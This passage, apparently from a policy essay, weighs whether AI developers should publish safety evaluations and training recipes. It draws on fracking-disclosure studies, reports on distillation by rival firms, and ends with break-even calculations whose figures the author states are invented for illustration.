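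Fetter and colleagues do not say whether the public gained or lost overall. Better mixtures spread faster, but companies may have discovered fewer new ones, and the researchers had no good way to value the experiments that companies did not run. They also left out any reduction in pollution, which was the purpose of the law.

### What publication did for the rivers

To measure pollution from fracking, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, collected 325,351 measurements of rivers, lakes and streams in 16 states between 2006 and 2019, and looked for four salts typical of fracking wastewater. Because the states adopted disclosure rules at different times, the researchers could compare areas with fracking to nearby areas without it, before and after each rule.

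Salt concentrations fell by 9–14% once companies had to publish. (The abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version gives 9–17%.) The fall was statistically significant for three of the four salts but generally not for bromide. Pollution normally peaks three to six months after drilling begins, when a lot of wastewater reaches the surface, and that peak shrank by 22%. Spills also became less frequent. Companies drilled slightly fewer wells, but more than 90% of the improvement came from operating them more carefully. The original pollution was well below toxic levels, so the study does not show how much anyone's health improved.

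Publication apparently worked through public pressure. Newspapers wrote more about fracking, campaign groups gained volunteers and protests became more common. The water improved most where a local newspaper or environmental group already existed, and where publicly traded companies owned more of the wells.

If the reports had stayed with the regulator, the harm that Fetter and colleagues found and the benefit that Bonetti and colleagues found would probably not have occurred, because rivals could not have copied the mixtures and protesters could not have used the information. Restricted disclosure can therefore provide the benefits of openness without the harms only if the regulator acts on what it reads.

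Letting companies keep their formulas secret while requiring them to disclose facts about harm may be a better compromise. All of the states let companies withhold the names of trade-secret chemicals, but not the amounts. Water quality improved somewhat more in states that made this exemption harder to get, but the difference was not statistically significant. How quickly companies had to publish did matter, as did website improvements that made the data easier to use. Bonetti and colleagues also found that the cleaner water depended mostly on how companies handled their waste, not on changes in the chemicals. The public may therefore have needed to know who was drilling, where and with what hazards more than it needed to know the whole mixture. The study can't prove this because the forms disclosed all of these things together.

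Some companies used the exemption when they had little to protect. In *Comply or Explain*, Jiang (2024) found that non-innovative fracking companies withheld more information about their chemicals when nobody was monitoring the water nearby. A forecast of what disclosure will cost should therefore not simply add up the secrets companies claim to have.

### Why AI could be different

A fracking form listed a well's ingredients, and the well's output was already public, so a rival could see which mixtures worked. An AI developer would reveal something similar if it published its full data mix and training methods alongside its test scores. A rival who sees only a score can learn that something worked, but not how. A general summary of training data, such as those developers have posted under AB 2013, reveals little more.

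Copying could hurt an AI developer more than it hurts a gas driller. Gas sells at a market price, so a driller whose mixture is copied can still sell everything it produces. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a rival that catches up can take those customers away. If drillers really did run fewer experiments when copying could hurt them so little, an AI developer forced to publish its best training methods might cut back further. However, AI methods go out of date quickly, so the developer may lose only a few months' advantage, and a rival without enough chips and engineers can't do much with frontier training methods.

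The benefits may not carry over to AI either. People living near a well could protest at the site, and scientists could check the river without the company's help. A dangerous AI model has no local community around it, and outsiders can't independently measure how carefully its developer behaves. Journalists, customers and insurers would have to supply the pressure. They follow the leading AI companies closely, but it is uncertain whether that would make a developer delay a profitable release.

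### What rivals can already take from the product

Secrecy is worth less if rivals can get the same advantage by using the product. One way is distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A company can send a chatbot many questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, without ever seeing the chatbot's weights, training data or training methods.

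On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on a massive scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is a common technique and is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice.

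An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones, but two people who know the Chinese developers described it as one of several factors.

Publishing a training recipe may do more harm if the official is right, even though secrets are already escaping. Companies that depend on imitating American models may lack good methods of their own, and a published recipe would supply them. If the companies have instead caught up largely through their own research, the same recipe would help them less.

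Distillation is an argument for disclosing information about how a released model behaves. Anyone with an account can measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests or how well it writes code, so a developer that publishes those figures gives away almost nothing. The argument does not cover tests of a version without safeguards, or of a model that the company uses only internally, because outsiders can't query either one. Developers can also make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding a model's written reasoning, which protects their methods better than redacting a safety framework does.

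### What developers already share

Developers voluntarily tell their competitors some things they don't tell the public. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all of its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

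The companies' agreement to warn one another weakens the argument that safety information must stay secret because rivals would profit from it. They have evidently decided that they gain more from sharing warnings than from watching a competitor make the same mistake. However, they share in confidence, each can decide what to pass on, and the agreement left out xAI and the Chinese developers, so it is better evidence for restricted disclosure than for publication.

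In their 2025 report for California, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that AI companies could disclose more than they do without losing legitimate protection for their trade secrets. IBM's high score in the Transparency Index supports this conclusion. But IBM does not depend on having the most capable model, so the same disclosure might hurt OpenAI or Anthropic more. The conclusion is most convincing for information that some frontier developers already publish, such as risk results and the names of evaluators. If one company can publish this information and stay competitive, a company that says it can't needs to give a specific reason.

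### Two break-even calculations

Nobody has measured these costs for AI, but a rough calculation can show which unknowns matter. All the numbers below are invented except the fall in research on training methods, which is assumed to match Png's figure of about 3%.

Suppose a law makes a developer publish one of two things. The first is the method behind its biological test, without the laboratory steps or the exact questions. The second is its complete training recipe, including the data mix. A serious accident would cost society $10 billion. The table shows the effects of publication in millions of dollars:

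| Effect on society | Evaluation method | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders find mistakes, which makes an accident less likely | +10 (0.1 percentage points) | +10 (0.1 points) |
| Rivals avoid repeating the work | +3 | +400 |
| Developers do less research | −2 | −120 |
| Companies train for the test, so someone has to replace it | −2 | 0 |
| Attackers or careless developers make an accident more likely | −1 (0.01 points) | −100 (1 point) |
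| Legal and administrative work | −1 | −10 |
| Total | +7 | +180 |

The −120 is based on three assumptions: developers spend $2 billion a year on training methods, publication reduces this by 3%, or $60 million, and each dollar of research brings three dollars of benefits. For each dollar that developers don't spend, society saves one dollar but loses three dollars of benefits, a net loss of two dollars.

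The table leaves out profits that move from the developer to its rivals or customers, because one side gains what the other loses. The developer would count them, and for the recipe they could be its largest cost. The table also leaves out lost cooperation and less candid records, because even an invented number for these would be hard to defend.

Competition has little effect on the result for the evaluation method, because the loss of research would have to be four and a half times as large to cancel the benefit. The result depends on whether publication prevents more accidents than it causes. The net benefit would fall to zero if publication made an accident more likely by 0.08 percentage points instead of 0.01. The law should therefore let the developer leave out the laboratory steps.

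The result for the recipe depends mainly on how much research developers would give up. Publication breaks even if research falls by 7.5%. If research fell by 3%, society would gain $180 million. If it fell by 42%, as the share of experimental wells did in Pennsylvania, society would lose about $1.4 billion. Neither 3% nor 42% is a good forecast for AI, since Png studied a modest change in the law and a count of unusual wells doesn't measure research spending. But the two fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, so a legislature can't tell from the existing evidence whether publishing the recipe would be worthwhile.

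Two other assumptions could reverse the result for the recipe. If half of the $400 million in savings went to foreign companies and the legislature did not count that half, the total would be −$20 million. And if an accident would cost more than $30 billion, the added danger would outweigh the other gains even if research fell by only 3%. A costlier accident strengthens the case for publishing the evaluation method, because publication makes accidents less likely overall. At $30 billion, the benefit rises from $7 million to $25 million.

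Of the $410 million in benefits from publishing the recipe, only $10 million comes from safety, and the rest is money that rivals save. If a regulator reading the recipe in confidence could find half of the mistakes that outsiders would, society would get $5 million of the safety benefit, less the cost of the review, with little risk to research. A legislature that wants safer models therefore doesn't need to put research at risk by requiring developers to publish the recipe. For the evaluation method, however, most of the benefit comes from letting outsiders check it.
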